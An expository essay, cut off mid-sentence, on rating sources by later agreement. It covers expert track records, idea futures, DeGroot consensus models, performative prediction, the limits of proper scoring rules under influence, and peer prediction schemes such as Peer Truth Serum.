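# Foresight and influence when sources are scored by later agreement

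## What it means to score a source by later agreement

An agreement score rates a source by how often other people later come to hold the views it stated. The source can be a person, a news outlet or an AI system. Versions of the idea appear in social media moderation, finance and the training of language models, usually where somebody wants to know whom to trust before the facts are known.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether the current weight-loss drugs are safe to take for thirty years. Nobody can check, because nobody has taken them for that long. The assistant finds a dozen commentators who disagree, including a couple of doctors, a health columnist and a podcaster. To decide how much weight to give each, it looks at older disputes and credits a commentator whenever the others later adopted that commentator's view. Some proposals for AI reliability tracking would work roughly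 this way. The columnist scores highest, because on eight of ten old questions she took a minority view that most of the others held two years later.

It would be better to check her record against the facts, where the facts exist. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) argues that past track records may be the best evidence a layperson has for choosing between rival experts. He thinks people who cannot judge a field can still judge an expert's record in it, because a claim they cannot check at one time can become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. Ground truth is an outcome of this sort, which people can check without asking what the group believes.

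For the drugs, ground truth is decades away. Agreement comes much sooner, and opinion often moves towards the truth. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) assumes that most scientific questions, if studied enough, will have one answer that stands out to nearly everyone who looks carefully. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, but whom geologists have considered right since the 1960s. A score that could identify people like Wegener early would be very useful. Fame is a doubtful substitute, since a Project Syndicate column on the credibility of pundits reports sceptics' worry that the mass media care less about reasoned debate than about catering to popular prejudice.

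Wegener's case also shows how much a source's score depends on who judges its claim. The reference panel is the people or systems whose judgments the source is scored against, and the consensus is the view they end up with, such as an average, a majority verdict, or a platform's final label. For the same claim, Wegener would score very low with a panel of geologists from 1930 and very high with a panel from 1970. Panel members have exposure to a source if they encountered its claim before judging, either directly or through others. Indirect exposure is easy to miss, because a geologist who never read Wegener may have had a teacher who did.

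### Three routes to a high score

The columnist could have got her eight out of ten in at least three ways, and the score would be the same in each case. Perhaps she was accurate, and read the trials better than her colleagues, who caught up as evidence came in. Perhaps she conformed, meaning that she is good at sensing where respectable opinion is heading and wrote that down in place of her own judgment. Or perhaps she had influence, and her two million readers, who include the other commentators, hold her views because she persuaded them.

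A source and a panel can agree because evidence of the truth reaches both, even if they have no contact with each other. This is the agreement the assistant is looking for. But the source can also influence the panel, which would produce agreement even if the source knew nothing at all. The score records only whether the two agree, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

Deleting the third arrow means imagining that nobody saw the source's claim. Any agreement that would still occur is anticipation. This is closer to what the assistant wants, but it is not yet accuracy, because a conformist also anticipates, as does a source that happens to share the panel's blind spots. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. They may have had similar training, used the same test results, or talked to each other.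 The agreement looks the same in each case, though these causes would lead to different patterns on other occasions.

A shared method can make agreement as misleading as copying can. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut and one person, Dawn, who judges it by head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies one. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker who knows all this should stay at about fifty-fifty, because the millions were bound to agree with one another. A strut-watcher scored by agreement with a panel of other strut-watchers will therefore get a perfect score, even though one answer in ten is wrong and nobody influenced anybody.

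Influence is not always a fault, either. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, describes two experts, Iris and Jill. Jill explains why a rival hypothesis cannot be true, and Iris checks the argument against what she already knows and agrees. Their verdicts are now statistically dependent, but the pair may well be more reliable than before. Wright is criticizing a purported proof that groups of experts are more reliable when their members are more independent. He points out that dependence makes agreement more likely, but that probability theory alone cannot establish whether the extra agreement is on true claims or false ones. A score that penalized the columnist for every mind she changed would therefore also penalize her for explaining the evidence well.

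### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Proper scoring rules are a well-tested way to reward honest forecasts when the outcome becomes known. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting what she really thinks. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

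Take a forecaster who believes that rain tomorrow is 70% likely. If she reports 0.7, her score will be 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Suppose she exaggerates and reports 0.9. Her expected score is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, for a true belief *q* and a report *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

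The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. She therefore expects a worse score if she reports a probability higher or lower than the one she believes.

The same algebra holds when forecasts are scored against a panel's verdict instead of the weather, but the rule then rewards predicting the verdict. Suppose a forecaster thinks a drug is 70% likely to be safe but, because opinion is against it, gives only a 20% chance that the panel will call it safe. Reporting 0.7 gives her an expected score of 0.41, while reporting 0.2 gives her 0.16, and lower is better. She therefore does best by reporting her honest opinion of what the panel will say, and anyone who reads 0.2 as her opinion of the drug mistakes her prediction of the verdict for her own judgment of the drug's safety.

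The guarantee also requires that she cannot affect the outcome. Her forecast cannot change whether it rains, but it might influence a panel. It would then be a performative prediction, one that changes the outcome it is about.

### Whether followers count as evidence

The philosopher Goldman raises the worry about influence when he asks whether a novice who faces two disagreeing experts should side with the one more experts support. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even ten thousand such followers would add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

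He shows this with Bayes' rule, which weighs a piece of evidence by how much likelier it is if a hypothesis H is true than if it is false. Let X be the event that the guru believes H. The guru's belief then has the weight

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H).

Let Y be the event that a second person believes H as well. Both beliefs together have this same weight multiplied by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).

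A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so both of these probabilities are 1 and the multiplier is 1. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

In a made-up example, a source asserts H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a listener starts at even odds. Hearing the source assert H raises the listener's probability of H to 80%. Agreement from a thousand reflectors leaves it at 80%. A single critical reader accepts the source's true claims 90% of the time and its false ones 30% of the time, so that reader's agreement raises the probability to about 92%.

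The result also applies to agreement scores. Once the columnist has asserted H, she is right exactly when H is true, so the same multiplier applies. Panel members who would have followed her just as readily if she were wrong should not change her credit, but a simple agreement score raises it for each of them.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind this argument and defends, with qualifications, siding with the view that more experts hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his main reply with a weather forecaster. People who rely on the forecaster may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging who predicts it well. If sensible people who know the forecaster's history all defer to him, their deference is a reason to trust him.

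This is partly right, as a case from Barnett shows. In a logic exam, Chad copies Beth's answer, but only after checking that she is good at logic. An onlooker who doesn't know the result of that check learns from the copied answer that Beth passed it. An onlooker who already knows she passed his check learns nothing more, and would have equally strong evidence for Beth's answer if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam. The evidence therefore comes from Chad's vetting. Similarly, if the columnist's followers each looked into her record and might have decided not to follow her, the fact that they follow her tells the assistant something about her, but each opinion of hers they repeat adds no further evidence.

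An ordinary agreement score doesn't include who vetted whom, so how we interpret it depends on whether we assume by default that the sources are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way may treat experts' opinions as independent. Goldman thought this unsafe because people who work in the same field so often get their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties. He seems right, especially about commentators, who read one another as part of their job.

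### Bets on scientific claims

Hanson approached the problem through incentives, complaining that academia rewards researchers for "telling a good story, rather than for being right". Publications, grants and tenure depend on what insiders think today, and he considers peer review a popularity contest. In the terms used here, a scientific career depends on an agreement score with current insiders as the reference panel.

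His remedy, idea futures, is a betting market on disputed scientific claims. A bank takes $10 and issues a pair of coupons, one worth $10 if the claim turns out true and the other worth $10 if it turns out false. People then trade the coupons. If the first kind sells for $3.20, that price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true. Wegener could have offered bets on continental drift at odds that implied a chance of at least 20%, and colleagues who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave that estimate unchallenged.

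Someone must eventually decide who won each bet. An author words the claim carefully, and a judging organisation agrees in advance to give a verdict on some date, perhaps a century away. The verdict can be partial, such as 98% for one answer. The judges' fee comes out of the stakes. If the pot is too small to cover the fee, the bank enters it in a lottery. For example, with $10 staked, a fee capped at 10% and a judge who costs $5, the lottery either raises the pot to $50, enough to pay the judge, or wipes it out, making judging unnecessary. Hanson prefers jurors who never had a stake in the question, are drawn at random from a large population, and deliberate in the open. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, Hanson (1995) has the patron who funds the market choose and monitor the experts who declare the result.

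This improves on peer review, because a distant jury with nothing to gain is harder to charm than next year's grant committee, and a bettor who is wrong loses money. But the jury is still a reference panel whose verdict is a consensus. Hanson is open about this. He leaves aside whether the opinion everyone would eventually reach is true, and says the scheme will have succeeded when it is known for "reliably predicting what will later become consensus in other social contexts". He also suggests paying the judges partly in bets that a later, independent group will uphold their verdict, which would score the judges by later agreement too. In the 1995 reply he grants that he assumes a fairly robust long-term convergence of opinion, which some may deny. He had already noted that people exposed to one another's opinions seem to converge faster than decision theory can justify, which is a problem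 for anyone who treats convergence as a sign of truth.

Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) raises a similar objection. Few bettors will have run an experiment, so most of them bring opinion to the market, and a consensus of scientists eventually decides what is true. But the post adds that this consensus forms after repeated experiments. A jury that can read a century of experiments can judge better than one that can read only opinion.

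Traders can also profit before the jury reaches a verdict. In one of Hanson's scenarios, a laboratory spends about $300,000 to measure the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle. It finds that a high mass is far less likely than the market believes, quietly bets against it, publishes, and tries to convince people. The price of the high-mass bet falls from 2.5% to 0.7%, and the laboratory sells out $400,000 richer, long before any verdict. In the story the laboratory was right, but its money came from changing other traders' minds, and a laboratory with a wrong result and a persuasive press office could try the same thing. Hanson replies that seasoned speculators are hard to fool and can profit by betting against a bluff. That is plausible for a busy market but less so for a thin one, where few people have any information.

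The problem is smaller when an experiment settles the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) describes a project in which Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, after running a prediction market on which of them would hold up. The market predicted this very well, and traders could not change the experiments' results by persuading each other. Patients' records could likewise settle a market on the thirty-year safety of weight-loss drugs, though anyone who sold before those records were available would get a price based on other traders' opinions.

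## How influence raises an agreement score: the mathematics

Suppose the columnist and ten less famous commentators each estimate how many patients in a thousand the weight-loss drugs will seriously harm over thirty years. They read one another's estimates and revise their own repeatedly until they all agree on one number. The assistant then scores each person by how close their first estimate was to that final number. To see how much of the columnist's score comes from her influence, we need a model of how people revise their estimates.

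The simplest standard model comes largely from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each person starts with a numerical opinion and gives fixed weights to other people's opinions and usually to their own. The weights add up to 1. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the previous round's opinions. If Ann puts weight 0.7 on her own estimate of 10 and 0.3 on Bob's estimate of 20, her next estimate is 13. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) uses this model to study when a large group finds the truth.

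Everyone ends up with the same number under two fairly weak conditions. Each person's opinion must be able to reach everybody else, at least through other people, and the opinions must not cycle, as they would if two people kept swapping views. As Golub and Jackson explain, somebody with the lowest opinion is always listening to somebody with a higher one, and the reverse holds at the top, so the range of opinion shrinks. The consensus is

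*c* = Σ *s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s starting opinion and *s*ᵢ is that person's influence. The influences add up to 1. Each person's influence is the sum of everyone's influence, multiplied by the weight they give that person, so people are influential when influential people listen to them. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on a similar principle.

A source can have a lot of influence even when others give it little weight. Suppose each of the ten commentators gives the columnist a weight of 15% and spreads the other 85% evenly over all ten commentators, including themselves. The columnist gives herself 90% and each commentator 1%. Her influence *s* then satisfies *s* = 0.9*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.6, and each commentator has an influence of 0.04. Her influence is this high because she hardly changes her view, while the commentators move towards it each round.

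### One loud source and ten quiet ones

Let the true number be μ, and let each starting opinion be μ plus an error. Assume that the errors are independent and average zero, and that person *i*'s error has variance σᵢ², which is also that person's expected squared error. Because the influences add up to 1, μ cancels when we subtract the consensus from an opinion:

*x*ᵢ − *c* = (1 − *s*ᵢ)*e*ᵢ − Σ *s*ⱼ*e*ⱼ, summing over everyone except *i*.

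Independence makes the cross terms vanish when we square this and take the average, which leaves

E(*x*ᵢ − *c*)² = (1 − *s*ᵢ)²σᵢ² + Σ *s*ⱼ²σⱼ².

Now suppose the columnist is a poor judge, with σ = 3, and the ten other commentators are decent ones, with σ = 1. Her expected squared distance from the consensus is 0.4² × 9 + 10 × 0.04² × 1 = 1.456. For each of the others, it is 0.96² × 1 + 0.6² × 9 + 9 × 0.04² × 1 = 4.176. This is nearly three times the columnist's distance, so she scores better on agreement even though her expected squared error is nine times theirs.

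We can also calculate how each of them would have scored if nobody had heard them, assuming that the others keep their relative influence when one person goes silent. Without the columnist, the consensus is a plain average of the ten quiet estimates, with an expected squared error of 0.1. Her expected squared distance from it is 9 + 0.1 = 9.1.

| | Influence | Squared error | Squared distance from consensus | Squared distance if nobody had heard the source |
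|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud source | 0.6 | 9 | 1.456 | 9.1 |
| Each quiet source | 0.04 | 1 | 4.176 | 4.531 |

The last column measures anticipation, and the column before it is the same figure multiplied by exactly (1 − *s*ᵢ)² to account for influence. This factor lowers the loud source's figure by 84% and a quiet source's by about 8%. The quiet sources still do badly in the last column because the loud source has made the consensus they are scored against less accurate. The expected squared error of the consensus is 3.256, so any one of the quiet sources would have been more accurate alone.

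Rearranging the formula shows when accuracy can still win. If *V* is the expected squared error of the consensus, the distance equals

σᵢ²(1 − 2*s*ᵢ) + *V*.

*V* is the same for every source, so the ranking depends only on σᵢ²(1 − 2*s*ᵢ). This term is negative for a source with more than half the total influence. That source beats every other one no matter how inaccurate it is, and its lead grows as it becomes less accurate, because its errors pull the consensus further from the other sources. If the columnist's σ is 10 instead of 3, her lead over a quiet commentator rises from 2.7 to 20.9. With σ = 3, she needs an influence of only about 0.45 to match the quiet commentators' score.

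This depends on the weights staying fixed. Real readers may stop listening to someone who keeps getting things wrong, and Golub and Jackson call the model rigid for leaving this out. But on a thirty-year question, her readers have no failures to notice yet.

### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson prove that a large enough panel removes this problem under one condition. They consider a sequence of ever larger groups whose members start with independent opinions that are right on average, lie within a fixed range and are never nearly perfect. The consensus converges to the truth if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks to zero as the group grows. Otherwise that person's private error keeps a positive weight in the consensus, however large the group becomes.

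Under the same condition, that the largest influence goes to zero, *V* also goes to zero and the distance formula reduces to σᵢ². So in this model, a score based on agreement measures accuracy in exactly those large groups that find the truth.

A large group does not necessarily reach an accurate consensus. Suppose that *n* people form a star, in which everyone listens equally to themselves and to one celebrity, and the celebrity listens equally to everyone. When attention runs both ways and people weight their contacts equally, influence is proportional to the number of contacts, counting oneself as a contact. The celebrity's influence is therefore *n*/(3*n* − 2), or about a third in any large group, even though the celebrity listens to everyone. A small clique can also make a large group's consensus inaccurate if everyone outside the clique gives it a share of attention, perhaps indirectly,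 that does not shrink toward zero as the group grows. Golub and Jackson find no general relation between how quickly a group reaches consensus and how accurate that consensus is.

The model also assumes that everyone starts with some evidence, which is unlikely when the question is a drug's long-term safety. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to groups where few people do. The weight of an informed person's opinion then depends on how much of the network is closer to that person than to any other informed person. According to a 2016 draft of the paper, networks that would pool everybody's evidence in DeGroot's version may fail to do so here. An early source can therefore be influential mostly because it reached people who had no opinion yet.

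Even a panel with no unusually influential members can share a bias, as Barnett's strut-watchers did. If everyone's estimate is too low by 2, the bias cancels when we compare one member with the consensus. A newcomer without the bias would have 4 added to her squared distance from the consensus because she is right. Golub and Jackson's theorem depends on independent, unbiased starting opinions as much as on the shape of the network.

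### Learning and steering

In DeGroot's model, a source changes opinions. Forecasts can also change events, and machine learning researchers have a more general theory that covers both effects. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

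*Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and thereby invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and responds continuously to the forecast, a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

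To measure how well a forecaster does in such a world, Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk. Write θ for a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

In ordinary machine learning the data do not depend on the model. Here θ appears twice, so there are two ways to reduce the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing D(θ) with the data D(φ) that would exist under some other model φ:

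PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the plus sign is the learning term, which measures how well the model predicts the world as it was. The bracket is the steering term, which is negative when the model has changed the world in a way that suits its predictions. The equation is a tautology, as they point out, so it holds without any assumptions. But the size of each term depends on the choice of φ, and a negative steering term does not show that anybody meant to steer.

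For an agreement score, the natural baseline is a world in which nobody saw the source's claim. With this baseline, the columnist's learning term is 9.1 and her steering term is 1.456 − 9.1 = −7.644. For a quiet commentator, the steering term is only about −0.36. An ordinary agreement score is the sum of the two terms, so separating them requires an estimate of what the panel would have thought if nobody had seen the claim.

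How much a source could gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this for digital platforms. For each action *f* that a firm might take, such as deploying a new recommendation algorithm, they average over users *u* how far each user's data *z*(*u*) would move. The firm's performative power is the largest such average:

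P = sup over *f* of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

The same definition applies to a columnist if we treat the panel members as the users, their final opinions as the data and the claims she could publish as the actions. In DeGroot's model, changing her starting opinion by *d* moves everyone's final opinion by *s* × *d*. If she can shift her published estimate by up to 10 patients in a thousand, her performative power is 6, while a quiet commentator's is 0.4.

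Hardt and colleagues prove that the best model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4*LP* above that of the best model that also takes its own effects into account. *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change, and *P* is the firm's performative power. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering the data rather than learning from them. The proof assumes that the loss does not jump when the data change slightly and that *P* covers every model the firm could deploy. Because 4*LP* is an upper limit, a firm with a lot of power may still gain little from steering.

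In a stylized market, a monopoly can have substantial power, while two firms with interchangeable services have none in equilibrium. Separate firms that collude can regain a monopolist's power. Similarly, if a hundred columnists repeat the same talking points and each moves the panel slightly, checking each one's influence separately would find little and miss their combined influence.

### Why proper scoring rules lose their guarantee

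So far the columnist has reported her actual estimate. A forecaster who knows about her own influence might report something different, and a proper scoring rule no longer prevents this.

Suppose she publishes a probability *p* that the panel will call the drugs safe, and that her forecast sways the panel so that the actual probability becomes

*q* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

The panel has a 30% chance of calling the drugs safe if she reports 0 and an 80% chance if she reports 1. Only one forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after she publishes it. That forecast is 0.6, the solution to *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

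As before, her expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). At 0.6 the first part is zero and the second is 0.24. If she reports 1, she is off by 0.2, which costs her 0.04, but the panel's verdict has become more predictable and the second part falls to 0.16. Her total is 0.20, so she does better by reporting a certainty that she knows to be false. Substituting for *q* reduces the whole expression to

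0.3 − 0.1*p*,

so her expected score improves with every increase in her report, and nothing special happens at the honest value. Taking the honest forecast of 0.6 as the baseline, a report of 1 has a learning term of 0.40, which is terrible, and a steering term of −0.20.

The effect is smaller when the panel is harder to move. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, the chance of heads is 60% if the forecaster reports 50%, and it moves by a quarter of any change in her forecast. The self-consistent forecast is about 63%. The forecast with the best expected score is 70%, which makes the true chance 65%.

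Whether a prediction comes true also depends on how people react to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital forecast. If a forecast says a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. A prediction that a patient will soon return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes it self-negating.

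If the panel reacts against the columnist, so that *q* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, the self-consistent forecast is again 0.6. Her best report is now 0.575, but it improves her expected score only from 0.24 to 0.23875. She has little reason to exaggerate, because doing so would push the outcome away from her forecast. She has much more reason to mislead a panel that trusts her.

An obvious remedy is to fine her for misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a family of responses that includes the 0.3 + 0.5*p* example and adds an audit whose expected cost grows with the distance between the report and the original probability, here 0.6. If that cost is the squared distance, the best report falls from 1 to 0.65. A fine ten times larger brings it to 0.605. Chan proves that no fine of this kind brings it all the way to the truth under any strictly proper scoring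 rule, except when the original probability is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. (Strictly proper means that, without influence, no other report does as well on average as the honest one.)

Chan's alternative is to pay a flat fee and rely on the audit alone, which makes honesty optimal. But the auditor must then be able to detect departures from the true probability, and someone who could do that would have much less need of a forecaster. Chan concedes that the audit assumes some knowledge of the truth.

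### How far a better rule can help

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine in general whether a better scoring rule would work. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, which is what self-consistent means above. They assume that the forecaster knows how the outcome will respond to the forecast and cares only about the expected score.

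Every strictly proper scoring rule can fail to reward honesty when forecasts influence outcomes. For any self-consistent forecast that gives every outcome some chance, the outcome probabilities can respond to forecasts in a way that makes a different forecast score better, even if those probabilities always move less than the forecast does. If we draw the response at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that the highest-scoring forecast is both honest and less than certain.

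Under the Brier score, the penalty for a small lie is very small, because it is the square of the lie, but the outcome's probability changes in proportion to the lie. If *f*′ is how strongly that probability responds to her report, the slope of her expected loss at the honest report is *f*′ × (1 − 2*q*). In the example this is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, so she can lower her expected loss by reporting a slightly higher probability. The slope is zero only if the outcome does not respond at that point or *q* is exactly a half.

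Oesterheld and colleagues also give a limit on how inaccurate the report can be. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the gap between the reported and the actual probability is at most half the strength of the response. A strength of 0.5 allows a gap of up to 0.25, and the columnist's gap was 0.2. If the outcome's probability moves by at most a tenth of any change in the forecast, the report can be off by at most five percentage points, which is reassuring for a minor source with an attentive panel. For other scoring rules, the limit depends on how sharply the rule penalizes small errors compared with how much the stakes vary.

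For yes-or-no questions, a specially chosen scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, but the stakes must then vary enormously with the probability. A forecaster might have millions of dollars riding on accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Any rule with such a tight guarantee provably has this kind of problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the response is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the response's strength. This limit applies to the columnist if "undecided" is added to the panel's possible verdicts.

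They also simulated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and the Brier score, of which 948 finished running. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 from the actual probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five numbers. These are toy responses, so we can't infer much from the averages about how far any real forecaster would stray.

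Another approach is to stop the forecaster from counting her own effect as a benefit. She could treat the current outcome probability as fixed, choose the best forecast for it, see how the outcome responds, and repeat. If she starts at 0 in the columnist example, her forecasts run 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on towards 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining a model this way converges if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets also end up close to self-consistent forecasts when each trader has little weight. This supports Hanson's preference for markets, at least for busy ones.

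Self-consistency may still not be enough. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, make the general point that a loss designed for accurate forecasting doesn't measure how good the outcomes are.

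### Samples that fulfil predictions and populations that negate them

The analysis so far takes people's response to a source as given. In practice, anyone scoring a source sees only some of the people it affects, and those people may respond differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn about a whole population from a sample when the model's predictions change the sample, the population or both. One of its examples is a route-planning app that a company tests on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

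The worst case is when people in the sample fulfil the predictions and people in the wider population do the opposite. For example, the app's predictions look excellent in a sample of San Francisco drivers who trust it and do what it predicts, but fail elsewhere because drivers there do the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues call such a sample an "empirical echo chamber".

They prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than it should. One part of the limit reflects ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with the share of the sample that reacted to the predictions, and disappears in a large sample only if that share goes to zero. This creates a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. Repeated retraining on the altered sample can make the limit much looser, so the model fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest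 limit. The later data are still useful for estimating how strongly the population will react.

In their example, which uses German employment records, 1,816 of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, or about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded respect two weeks later. With 95% confidence, the model's loss on the whole population could then exceed its loss on the sample by at most about 0.30. Sampling error contributed 0.01 to this bound, and the 3% who changed contributed 0.29. The bound covers the worst case, so the real gap may be much smaller.

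The proofs assume that small changes in the model or the data have limited effects on what happens next, that the loss function is well behaved, and that the sample was drawn at random before anybody reacted. A panel of the columnist's readers would violate the last assumption, because they chose to read her, and they are also the people most likely to fulfil her predictions.

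## When paying people to agree produces honest reports

The columnist's readers make a bad panel because they chose her and she can influence their opinions. With a better panel, rewarding agreement can give people a reason to be honest. Peer prediction methods are designed to do this when no ground truth is available, by paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. Nobody can look up how many lives a policy would have saved or whether a restaurant is pleasant, so anyone who wants to reward good answers to such questions has little to compare them with except other people's answers.

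### A diner with a minority opinion

The simplest scheme is output agreement, which pays two people a fixed sum if they give the same answer and nothing if they don't. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, show that this produces honest reports when each person thinks the other most likely observed the same thing they did. For example, two people who count the customers in a restaurant at the same moment should each report what they counted.

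Opinions about the food are harder. Suppose 90% of diners like the restaurant, and everybody knows this. One diner has a bad meal. She now thinks less of the place, but still sees a 70% chance that the next diner will report a good meal. If a review site pays her $1 for matching that diner, she expects 70 cents for writing "good" and 30 cents for writing "bad", so she writes "good". If every unhappy diner reasons this way, they all conform and the site gets only good reviews, even though no diner has influenced another.

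Peer Truth Serum fixes the scheme by paying more for matches on rarer answers. The site publishes the share *R* of past reviews that gave each answer, and a match on that answer pays $1/*R*. The unhappy diner now expects 0.7/0.9 = $0.78 for saying "good" and 0.3/0.1 = $3 for saying "bad". If unhappy diners put the chance of another good report at 70%, happy diners must put it at about 92% to be consistent, which gives the following expected payments when other people are honest.

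| The diner | Chance that the next report is "good" | Expected pay for "good" | Expected pay for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a bad meal | 70% | $0.78 | $3.00 |
| Had a good meal | 92% | $1.02 | $0.78 |
| Never ate there | 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Both kinds of diner do best by telling the truth. Someone who never ate there expects $1 whatever they write, so the site can subtract $1 from every payment so that guessers earn nothing on average.

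The scheme works because a bad meal triples the probability the diner assigns to another bad report, even though a good report is still more likely. In general, an observation must raise the probability of the matching answer by a larger factor than that of any other answer. With only two answers, this holds whenever having an experience makes people think it is more likely for others too. Faltings and colleagues prove that, up to scaling, no other payment rule produces honest reports under this condition while leaving guessers nothing to gain.

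The diners must also start with the same beliefs, and the published shares must be close to those beliefs. If the site is new and shows only 5% bad reviews, while diners believe the figure is 10%, a happy diner expects $0.97 for "good" and $1.56 for "bad", so she expects to earn more by lying. Faltings and colleagues call such a lie helpful because it moves the published share towards what the diners believe. Once the share gets close enough, honest reporting pays more again.

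Helpful lies lead to the truth only if the diners' shared belief is more accurate than the site's published figure, or at least wrong in a direction that moves the figure the right way. If a famous critic convinced everyone that 30% of the meals were bad when the true figure was 10%, diners would profit by reporting bad meals they never had, and the published share would rise towards 30%. So someone who changes what people believe before they report can still influence the result. Faltings and colleagues also prove that no rule that collects only people's answers can avoid this without some restriction on their starting beliefs.

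The other danger is collusion, which the proofs assume does not happen. If all the diners agreed to write "bad" every time, the first diners would collect $10 each, compared with an average of $1.22 for honest reports. In simulations of a network of privately owned air pollution sensors, Faltings and colleagues found that only a colluding majority could game an adapted version of the scheme.

They also tested Peer Truth Serum on real people, randomly assigning users of a platform called Swissnoise to either it or an ordinary prediction market. The questions included whether Scotland would become independent. The two methods were about equally accurate. This is encouraging, although users who expect the outcome to become known may forecast it out of habit.

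Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require knowing what people believed beforehand. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everybody else will answer. Predictions earn more when they are accurate, and answers earn more when they are more common than people predicted. If diners predict on average that 6% will report a bad meal, and 10% do, then "bad" scores well. An unhappy diner has reason to expect this, because her own bad meal makes her think that bad meals are more common than others realise. But predicting the share of every possible answer can take much more effort than giving one.

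### Markets that settle themselves

These schemes collect people's answers separately, but to judge whether a drug is safe, we would like people to pool their evidence. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that pools evidence without anyone ever learning the outcome.

1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with some private evidence and reports a probability, once.
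2. After every report, a random draw decides whether the market stops. If the chance of stopping is 1%, the market will have 100 reporters on average.
3. The last reporter's forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last *k* reporters receive a flat fee. The organiser pays all the earlier ones according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, judged by the final forecast.

If the previous forecast was *p*, the reporter says *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

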